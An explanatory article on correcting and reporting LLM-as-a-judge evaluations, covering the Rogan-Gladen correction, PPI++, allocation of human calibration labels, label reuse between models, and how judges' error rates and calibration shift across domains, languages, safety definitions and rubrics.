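Suppose a share θ of a chatbot's answers is truly correct. The judge passes most of these, but it also passes some of the incorrect ones. Its pass rate p is therefore:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

In the earlier example, with a true rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. With the same judge, the size and direction of the error depend on how good the chatbot is:

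| Truly correct | Judge's pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The judge makes weak chatbots look better than they are and strong ones look worse. Testing more answers doesn't remove this bias and only narrows the interval around the wrong number. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with these error rates and found that the usual 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except where the bias was close to zero.

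### Solving for the true rate

Collecting the terms in θ brings in Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1):

p = θ × J + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

For the example, this is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6, the true rate.

Dividing by J magnifies errors in the pass rate. A one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.6, and a 10-point error when J is 0.1. The formula can also give a rate below 0% or above 100%, in which case evaluators report 0% or 100%.

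### How wide the interval should be

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, so there are three sources of uncertainty. If the judge grades n test answers, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers for calibration, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ ] / J²

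Take 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind:

1. The test answers contribute 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 = 0.000224.
2. The estimate of sensitivity contributes 0.36 × 0.09 / 100 = 0.000324.
3. The estimate of specificity contributes 0.16 × 0.21 / 100 = 0.000336.
4. The total is 0.000884. Dividing by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00246, and the square root of that is 0.0496.
5. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0496, or 9.7 percentage points.

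The corrected result is therefore 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. The uncorrected pass rate would have a margin of only 2.9 points, but its interval, from 63% to 69%, doesn't contain the true rate. Having the judge grade 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would narrow the corrected margin only to 8.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled answers.

Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment for calibration sets of this size. It adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each group of labelled answers, makes a similar change to the test set, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. Here the adjusted interval runs from 50.3% to 70.2%. In their simulations, the adjusted intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every level of accuracy.

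### How to divide the human labels

The two kinds of labelled answers don't always deserve equal numbers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the split that minimises the variance:

m₁ : m₀ = θ √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) : (1 − θ) √(specificity × (1 − specificity))

In the example, the two sides are 0.180 and 0.183, so labeling 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers is almost ideal. But if 90% of the chatbot's answers were correct, the best split of 200 labels would be about 171 correct answers and 29 incorrect ones. That split would reduce the margin from 9.7 points to 8.2.

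An evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind, estimating the error rates from them, and using a simpler formula to divide the remaining labels. For the chatbot with 90% correct answers, that formula would ideally give a split of 150 and 50, with a margin of 8.4 points.

Evaluators don't know which answers are incorrect until someone labels them, so if 60% of answers are correct, finding 100 incorrect ones takes about 250 labels. Labelling only the answers the judge marked incorrect would be quicker, but it would miss the incorrect answers that the judge passed and so make the judge's specificity look perfect. Most evaluators will therefore label a random sample and accept whatever split of correct and incorrect answers it gives.

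### When the judge isn't worth using

An evaluator with human labels for 200 randomly chosen items could simply report the share marked correct. If the true rate were 60%, the margin of error would be 6.8 points, compared with about 10 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Using the judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, even though the judge is right 82% of the time.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% and the true rate must be close enough to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met these conditions, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

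Newer judges often fail this test too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels than direct grading, even with the ideal split and if finding incorrect answers took no effort. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none would have.

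A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how many human labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but an evaluator using it would have needed four times as many human labels as an evaluator grading the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5. The best combination, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, would have needed about 31% fewer labels than direct grading.

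If the evaluator grades directly, the tested model's own confidence can help choose the sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and drew 200 labels in proportion to group size. The typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Drawing the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to small groups. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, as long as they separate better answers from worse ones.

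### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the judge is to start from the human labels and let the verdicts adjust them. This is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are uninformative. For a pass rate, the method works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of the chatbot's answers. Suppose they mark 126 of 200 as correct, or 63%.
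2. The judge grades the same 200 answers and passes 136, or 68%.
3. The judge grades another 1,000 answers, which nobody has labelled, and passes 66%.
4. The evaluator adjusts the human figure by part of the difference between the two pass rates.

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

The judge is too lenient on both sets, so its leniency cancels out in the subtraction. The remaining difference suggests that the 200 labelled answers were slightly better than usual. With a weight λ of 0.53, the estimate is 63 + 0.53 × (66 − 68) ≈ 61.9%.

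The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the human labels:

λ = covariance of labels and verdicts / [(1 + m/n) × variance of verdicts]

Here m is the number of labelled answers and n is the number of test answers. With the judge's true error rates, this is 0.144 / (1.2 × 0.2244) ≈ 0.53. In practice, the evaluator estimates the covariance and variance from the data. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, the covariance is zero and the estimate is the human rate.

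The Rogan-Gladen correction turns out to be the same formula with a different weight. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that setting λ to 1/J gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen result. This makes the methods easy to compare. For 200 random labels and 1,000 test answers, the margins are:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 6.8 points |
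| PPI++ | 0.53 | 5.6 points |
| Original PPI | 1 | 6.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J = 1.67 | 9.9 points |

PPI++ does as well here as about 294 human labels would without a judge, so the judge has saved about 94 labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally. When the calibration and test answers come from the same source and both sets are large, Rogan-Gladen has higher variance than original PPI unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, no other standard estimator has lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight.

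They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Only 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per dataset, were available for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ was far better than Rogan-Gladen, but the calibration votes alone would give an interval about 24–26 points wide, so there is no sign that either judge added anything to them.

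Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb for predicting when a judge will be useful: the squared correlation between its verdicts and human labels should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the example scores 0.39. The estimated weight becomes unstable with very few labels, and Arawjo's software doesn't report corrected results from fewer than 15.

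The same work shows why a judge's scores may still need correcting even when they agree well with people's. In its simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores often found differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such a judge has little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

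Both corrections also work with more than two grades. Rogan-Gladen then needs a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve a given grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that avoided the extremes. The judge put 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to 265. PPI++ works on average scores directly. But if the relationship between the judge's scores and people's isn't a straight line, Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals by estimating the average human score separately for each score the judge gives.

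### When the labelled answers come from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen, because human labels are expensive and evaluators tend to reuse them. Suppose an evaluator labelled answers from last year's chatbot, which was right 60% of the time, and now wants to test a new one that is right 90% of the time. The judge passed 66% of the old answers and passes 84% of the new ones. If its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the two methods give:

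- **Rogan-Gladen:** (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%
- **PPI++ with a weight of 0.53:** 60 + 0.53 × (84 − 66) ≈ 70%

PPI++ is wrong by 20 points because it starts from the human rate on the old answers and adjusts it only part of the way toward the rate on the new answers. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the share of correct answers in a simulated calibration set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

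This is consistent with the proof by Chen and colleagues, which applies when the calibration and test answers come from the same source. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the answers under test should use PPI++. An evaluator who has only old labels can't safely use PPI++, and Rogan-Gladen will work only if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct.

That condition is hard to meet. GPT-5 was far more likely to pass its own faulty code than another model's, and length and formatting, which differ between chatbots, can sway judges. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This requires enough labels in every group, and it helps only if the evaluator has chosen the right groups.

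### Comparing two models with one set of labels

A company is most tempted to reuse labels when it already has them for its current model and wants to know whether a new one is better. Fiedler tested this kind of reuse with Gemma 3 12B as the new model and Qwen 2.5 7B as the current one. Both answered the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The answer key provided the true labels, so Fiedler could check every estimate. He used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

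Mistral Large judged the answers. The last column gives the difference with its 95% interval:

| Estimate of accuracy | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
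| PPI++, each model's own labels | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

Gemma was the better model by about 5 points, but it appeared 13 points worse in the raw pass rates and 33 points worse after the correction with shared labels. The true difference was well outside the corrected estimate's interval.

The cause is that the judge treated the two models differently:

| Judge's performance | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
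|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 |

It rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. That alone was enough to reverse the raw result.

Sharing Qwen's labels then made the error larger. When both models use the same specificity and J, the specificity cancels out and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, or −0.127 / 0.382 ≈ −0.33. Dividing by J makes sense when the judge has the same error rates for both models and has therefore shrunk a real gap. Here the gap came from differences in the judge's error rates between the models, and the division multiplied it by 2.6. Fiedler shows that any method that shares calibration between models has to divide by J, so another formula for shared calibration wouldn't avoid the problem.

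The error in Gemma's corrected accuracy also follows from the two sets of error rates. For a large calibration set, it is:

[θ × (J_Gemma − J_Qwen) − (specificity_Gemma − specificity_Qwen)] / J_Qwen

This gives [0.766 × (−0.289) + 0.047] / 0.382 ≈ −0.46, so sharing Qwen's labels would make Gemma's accuracy look 46 points too low. The actual error was 52 points, and the remaining 6 points come from the limited number of questions.

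Using Gemma's own labels removes this bias, but because Gemma's J is 0.094, the correction multiplies every sampling error by more than ten. The resulting interval, from −0.635 to +0.528, is too wide to show which model is better.

### Why PPI++ also missed

With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated Gemma's lead. The interval started at +0.059, just above the true lead of +0.048. With twice as many labels, PPI++ estimated a lead of +0.142, and the interval, from +0.090 to +0.195, was even further from the true lead.

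Fiedler attributes this to the judge's poor quality, but much of it seems to come from an unlucky calibration sample. The reported error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen answered 163, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ starts from the calibration labels and relies on the judge's verdicts to detect that they are unusual.

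This judge couldn't do that. With all the labels, the best weight for Gemma was only about 0.05, so its estimate stayed close to the one from the labels alone. For Qwen the weight was about 0.41, and the judge moved the estimate in the wrong direction because it passed a smaller share of Qwen's answers on the test questions than on the calibration questions, although a larger share of the test answers was correct. The experiment used only one split of the biology questions, so it can't show how often PPI++ intervals would miss the true value in general.

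The judging prompt may also have made the judge look worse than it was. The judge saw the model's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the label recorded only whether the final answer was right. A calibration set is useful only if the people labelling it and the judge answer the same question. Here, if Gemma 3 reached a correct answer through poor or incomplete reasoning, rejecting it would count as a judging error. Gemma 4 31B, the second judge, had exactly the same sensitivity on Gemma 3's answers, which suggests that something about those answers caused the rejections.

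### Warning signs in other subjects

In biology, the difference between the two values of J was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125, which would have been a clear warning against sharing labels. But sharing labels can be unsafe even when the interval includes zero, as it did in mathematics, where J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen. The true accuracy gap there was +0.003, but the shared correction estimated it as −0.089, with an interval entirely below zero. PPI++ estimated it as −0.009.

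A raw comparison can also be right by accident. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The two errors were nearly equal and cancelled out, so the raw difference (+0.025) almost matched the true one (+0.026) and would have made the judge look excellent to anyone who checked only that.

Checking whether J is stable requires labels for both models, so sharing then saves much less labeling, and PPI++ can use those labels directly. Sharing might still reduce labeling later if J has been stable across several similar models, though each new model could be an exception. For leaderboards with many models, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to combine human votes with a judge's predictions in a single ranking.

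### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for published results, which comes down to five items:

- the estimate, with a statement of whether it is raw or corrected and by which method
- the number of human labels and whether each model had its own
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals
- for a comparison, the difference in J between the models, with an interval
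- the interval for the result itself, and whether it covers the choice of test items, the choice of calibration items and variation between runs of the judge

Evaluators should also report how they chose the labelled answers, because PPI++ depends on it. For the chatbot in the example, a full report could read: "The judge passed 66% of 1,000 answers. People labelled a random sample of 200 other answers from the same chatbot. After using these labels to correct the judge's result with PPI++, we estimate that 61.9% of the chatbot's answers are correct (95% interval 56.3% to 67.5%)." The report would then give the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

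Fiedler sets no minimum for J, but if its interval reaches zero, the labels haven't shown that the judge is better than guessing. The evaluator should then rely on the human labels or collect more of them. If J clearly differs between two models, the evaluator shouldn't present a comparison based on raw verdicts or shared labels as evidence that one is better. The same applies when the models are nearly tied, because a bias of a few points can then reverse their order.

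Trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable one would defeat the purpose of correcting. In the biology test, the estimates ranged from −0.330 to +0.149, and three of the four had intervals that excluded both zero and the true value. Gemma's J was 0.094, so the defensible conclusion was that this judge could not identify the better model.

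## Moving a judge to a new task, domain or standard

An LLM judge's error rates apply to the kind of item it was tested on. A company that has checked its judge on English support answers may next want it to grade Korean answers, long reports, or the same support answers under a stricter refund policy. Any of these changes can affect the error rates, and a judge that ranks near the top on one benchmark can rank near the bottom on another.

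### Three kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter or language | From banking questions to medical ones, or from English to Korean | Whether the judge knows the terms and facts, how often it is right on newly labelled items, and whether experts agree with one another |
| Kind of output | From short answers to ten-page reports or computer code | The error rates, the share of unreadable verdicts, the flip rate, and biases such as position and length |
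| Standard for the same output | The same health answers, but any advice on doses must now include a warning | Whether verdicts change on the items where the old and new standards differ |

A change of standard is easier to get wrong than a change of task or domain, because the failure may barely lower accuracy on an ordinary test set. If the old and new standards agree on 90% of items, a judge that keeps applying the old one loses at most 10 points of accuracy.

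Alloula, Licini and colleagues, whose experiments on changing standards come next, write a verdict as two steps:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here h identifies the content of the item x, and g applies the standard s to that content. If a judge doesn't recognize a slang word for a drug, the error is in h. If it recognizes the word but applies its developer's idea of safety instead of the user's, the error is in g. More information about the item can correct an error in h but not one in g.

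### Do judges follow a new definition of "unsafe"?

To find out, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges different definitions of an unsafe request. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were models trained specifically to classify safety. The main test set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the right label under any definition:

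- **Standard:** a request is unsafe if it contains severe content in one of five categories, such as self-harm, sexual content or misinformation. Neutral information is safe.
- **Variant A:** any mention of self-harm is safe, and any mention of sexual content is unsafe.
- **Variant B:** any mention of any of the five categories is unsafe, including a question about where to find help with self-harm.
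- **Ball sports:** a request is unsafe only if it mentions a ball sport.

Removing the standard definition from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 points. The judges had already learned much the same definition in training, so a normal agreement test can't show whether they use the one in the prompt.

Under variants A and B, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when they should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

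That comparison probably overstates the failure slightly. Balanced accuracy was only 67% under the standard definition, so the judges had already mistakenly given some requests the label that the new definition required, and those verdicts didn't need to change. But the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers asked them to sort the requests into "category 1" and "category 2" without mentioning safety. This suggests that the word "unsafe" brings in a definition from training that the prompt can't easily replace.

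The neutral labels did not always make the verdicts more accurate. These are the balanced accuracies on the multilingual set, first for judging requests alone and then for judging a chatbot's answers to them:

| Definition | Requests: safe/unsafe | Requests: category 1/2 | Answers: safe/unsafe | Answers: category 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
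| Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The neutral labels recovered all the lost accuracy for requests under variant A, but with them the judges did no better than guessing on answers under variant B. A count of changed verdicts includes changes in the wrong direction, so it should always be reported with accuracy. The neutral prompt also listed what belonged in each category by topic, and this clearer layout may explain some of its success.

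Most judges scored above 95% when they applied the ball-sports rule to texts about sports and unrelated subjects, where nothing conflicted with it. The judges then applied the rule to the multilingual requests. None of these mentioned a ball sport, so every request counted as safe, however harmful. Most judges followed the rule here too, but the two Claude models, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya and Nvidia's safety classifier misclassified more than 15% of the requests.

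GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most to new definitions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among those that adapted least. Adaptability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so the most accurate judge may not follow an unusual policy. With only 13 judges, though, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

### Evidence that judges do respond to policy changes

Alloula and colleagues cite one contrary result from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), in which some judges did adapt when a strict policy became a lenient one. The paper's conclusion is less encouraging than the citation suggests, because the judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of the policy as to real changes in its meaning. Some of the apparent adaptation may therefore be sensitivity to wording. The main experiment covered four judges and one base policy. Most of the judges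 were small, but the finding also held for a frontier-scale one.

Alloula and colleagues reworded the prompt in three ways and found that most judges' accuracy stayed steady. But those rewordings preserved the category definitions, and accuracy can stay steady while individual verdicts change, if about as many become wrong as become right. A team adopting a new policy should therefore run two tests on the same items, one that changes the policy's meaning and one that changes only its wording. The first should change many more verdicts than the second.

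### Reversed scales and criteria that conflict

Training also affects how judges interpret the numbers on a scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels without changing their definitions, so that a low number could mean excellent work. Once converted back, the scores differed from those given under the original numbering by more than rerunning the judge would explain. Larger models were no more reliable. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks. If an organisation's own scale runs from 1 for best to 5 for worst, it is safer to give the judge a scale on which 5 is best and reverse the scores afterwards.

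A rubric can also fail to determine which answer is better, and the judge may then pick one without saying how it chose. For example, a rubric that asks for accuracy and clarity doesn't decide between a more accurate answer and a clearer one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested judges on answers with five yes-or-no criteria and an explicit rule. One answer wins only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one; otherwise the judge must call them equal or decline to choose. The judges still picked winners that the rule didn't support. In all 577 such cases where the judge picked the same answer after the order was changed, it had chosen the one that met more criteria, although the rule didn't allow that as a reason.

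In a looser test with ordinary text, GPT-6.1 Sol failed to state the extra assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of the conflicting cases. People may well share that assumption, so the judge can agree with them without applying the written standard. A disagreement would appear only when the team's priorities differ from the usual ones. A rubric for a new domain should therefore specify which criterion takes priority when two conflict.

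### Does a confidence correction survive the move?

Teams often use a judge's stated confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. This requires the confidence to be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers the judge calls 80% likely to be correct should be correct.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A judge that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is accurate but overconfident. One that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts are poor and its confidence can't be used to identify the doubtful ones.

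Developers can correct overconfidence with labelled examples. Two common methods adjust the logit of the stated probability s, ln(s / (1 − s)). Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T, and Platt scaling multiplies it by a and adds b. Both convert the result back to a probability. With T = 2, for example, a stated 95% becomes 81%. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, so a judge can still rank them equally well on a new task even if its probabilities become badly wrong.

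In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They used eight tasks of 40 items each, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code. Thirteen judges gave the probability that a small model's answer was correct. The researchers fitted each correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 items from another. A second set of answers, from a different model, brought the total number of these transfers to 1,176.

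The main results cover 448 transfers with eight judges of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better:

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | 0.362 | 34% |
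| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

The paper's headline compares the 34% with the 9%, but those two rows differ in method as well as in the source of the labels. Within each method, local labels cut the harm from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling and only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling, the simpler correction, transfers fairly well, perhaps because it has only one parameter to estimate.

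These judges were also so weak that the best correction did little more than remove their overconfidence. Giving every answer a 50% chance would score 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more useful case, though it was the only frontier judge and had just 56 transfers. Its uncorrected score was 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task made that worse by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new task improved the score by the same amount and made no transfer worse.

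A drop in accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the correction would fail. The correlation between the two was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 on the second set of answers. Afrin and Shihab show why with a simple case. On the old task, a judge assigns a 25% probability of being correct to half the answers and 75% to the rest, and both match the true rates. On the new task it assigns the same probabilities, but the true rates are swapped. Half the answers are correct on each task, so the accuracy gap is zero, yet every stated probability is now off by 50 points.

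Any confidence cut-off also needs rechecking on a new task. When the researchers accepted answers with a probability of at least 50%, Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks reduced the share accepted from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse overall. Temperature scaling can't change which answers are accepted at a 50% cut-off, because it moves probabilities towards or away from 50% but never across it.

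### Agreement with experts in medicine and other fields

Healthcare has the largest collection of evidence on judges in a specialist field. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies, of which a minority gave comparable figures for agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
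| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians are fairly high, but they are a poor guide to any particular medical task. Judges reached 89% agreement when checking 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries against patient records, and 73% when rating mental-health counselling. GPT-5.2 agreed with experts only 66% of the time on whether two biomedical terms matched exactly, matched loosely or were unrelated. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the review, so many of the other figures come from older models.

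Small changes to a test could affect a judge's agreement with humans as much as a change of subject. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is much easier, because either answer will do so when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question.

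Research plans are even harder to judge. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared pairs of plans in each of 100 samples. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the experts' majority 50.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08, and a majority vote of three judges matched it 69.2% of the time. Agreement was 78–84% on whether a plan addressed the stated requirements and 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. As in medicine, judges agreed most with the experts on criteria about things they could find in the text.

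A judge can also agree with people as well as they agree with one another and still miss what a field cares about. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on a forum for cooks. GPT-5-nano judged which answers were more helpful, and three people per forum checked 60 pairs:

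| Forum | Judge with each person | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 62–78% (kappa 0.23–0.55) | 69% (kappa 0.25) |
| Cooking | 62–80% (kappa 0.22–0.48) | 77% (kappa 0.30) |

The judge transferred well by this test, but it didn't penalize models trained on engineering answers for explaining how to roast a turkey as a problem of heat and fat management. When Karouzos and colleagues told it to prefer a professional cook's manner and mark down engineering jargon, the win rates of models trained only on engineering data fell by 3 to 4 points. Comparing the judge with people hadn't revealed the problem, because the people weren't required to know about cooking and answered the same general question about helpfulness. Nobody compared the revised judge's decisions with those of cooks, so it is unclear whether the new prompt matches their standard.

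### The same answer in another language

An ideal judge would give the same verdict on an answer and its translation. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested this by treating each language's verdicts as a separate rater's and calculating Fleiss' kappa across the languages. The average was about 0.3, according to a 2026 review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*. The judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

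The inconsistency may be smaller than that figure suggests. Fu and Liu had the judges assess the reference answers, so the right verdict was always "yes" or the top grade. If a judge says "yes" 90% of the time in every language, a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to 87% raw agreement. The judge would still contradict itself on about one translation in eight, which is a lot when every answer is correct.

A judge's consistency across languages is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a judge on six multilingual datasets. It was most consistent on hard exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but its accuracy there was 56%, the second lowest of the six. It was most accurate on story completion, at 74%, where its kappa was only 0.24.

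Results in one language don't predict which judge will be best in another. Among Alloula and colleagues' 13 judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. Judges can also do much worse in languages with less training data. In one study covered by the multilingual review, judges agreed with people markedly less in Bengali and Odia than in the other languages. Li and colleagues report that judges in a global-health study were less accurate and more expensive in Kinyarwanda than in English.

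### Adapting a judge without retraining it

A team can retrain a judge for a new domain, but changing the prompt takes fewer resources and is worth trying first. The evidence that prompt changes work is mixed.

**Explaining unfamiliar terms** helps when the judge doesn't know them. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, near the end of most of the judges' training data. A short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, and brought the older Llama 3.1 70B close to GPT-5.2. The change ranged from a gain of 0.09 for GPT-oss-20B to a slight loss for Qwen3. Explanations of regional terms in the multilingual set gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm, so adding a glossary carries little risk.

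**A task-specific rubric** matters most when the local standard differs from the common one. The safety experiments showed that a rubric adds almost nothing if the judge already applies the standard it describes, and that a judge may not follow a rubric that describes an unusual standard.

**Generated rubrics** save experts from writing criteria for every question. Liu, Yan and colleagues built a system that derives the criteria from the differences between two answers:

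1. A large model examines a preferred answer and a rejected one on the qualities relevant to the question, quoting the passages that support each point.
2. It turns the differences into a short list of criteria.
3. A judge applies the criteria to the same pair, and the system discards any list that leads to the wrong winner.
4. A smaller model learns from the surviving lists to write criteria for new pairs.

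In one example, two answers summarise a company's website, and the longer one breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the longer answer for its detail. It chose the shorter one when given the generated rubric, which required that the summary not be cut off.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, report these accuracies with an unmodified Qwen3-8B as the judge:

| Rubric | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
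|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Generator trained on rubrics written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Generator trained on rubrics from contrasts | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The generator learned from 3,000 examples, but 1,000 were enough for an average of 85.6%. Fine-tuning the judge as well raised the average only to 87.0%.

These gains are large, but the generator sees both answers before it writes the criteria, so it may already have done much of the judging. If one answer breaks off mid-sentence, for example, a rule against doing so is an obvious choice. All three benchmarks also test general preferences, and the training examples covered similar ground, so the results don't show how well the generator would work in a hospital or a law firm. A specialist team would need to train it on preference pairs from its own field.

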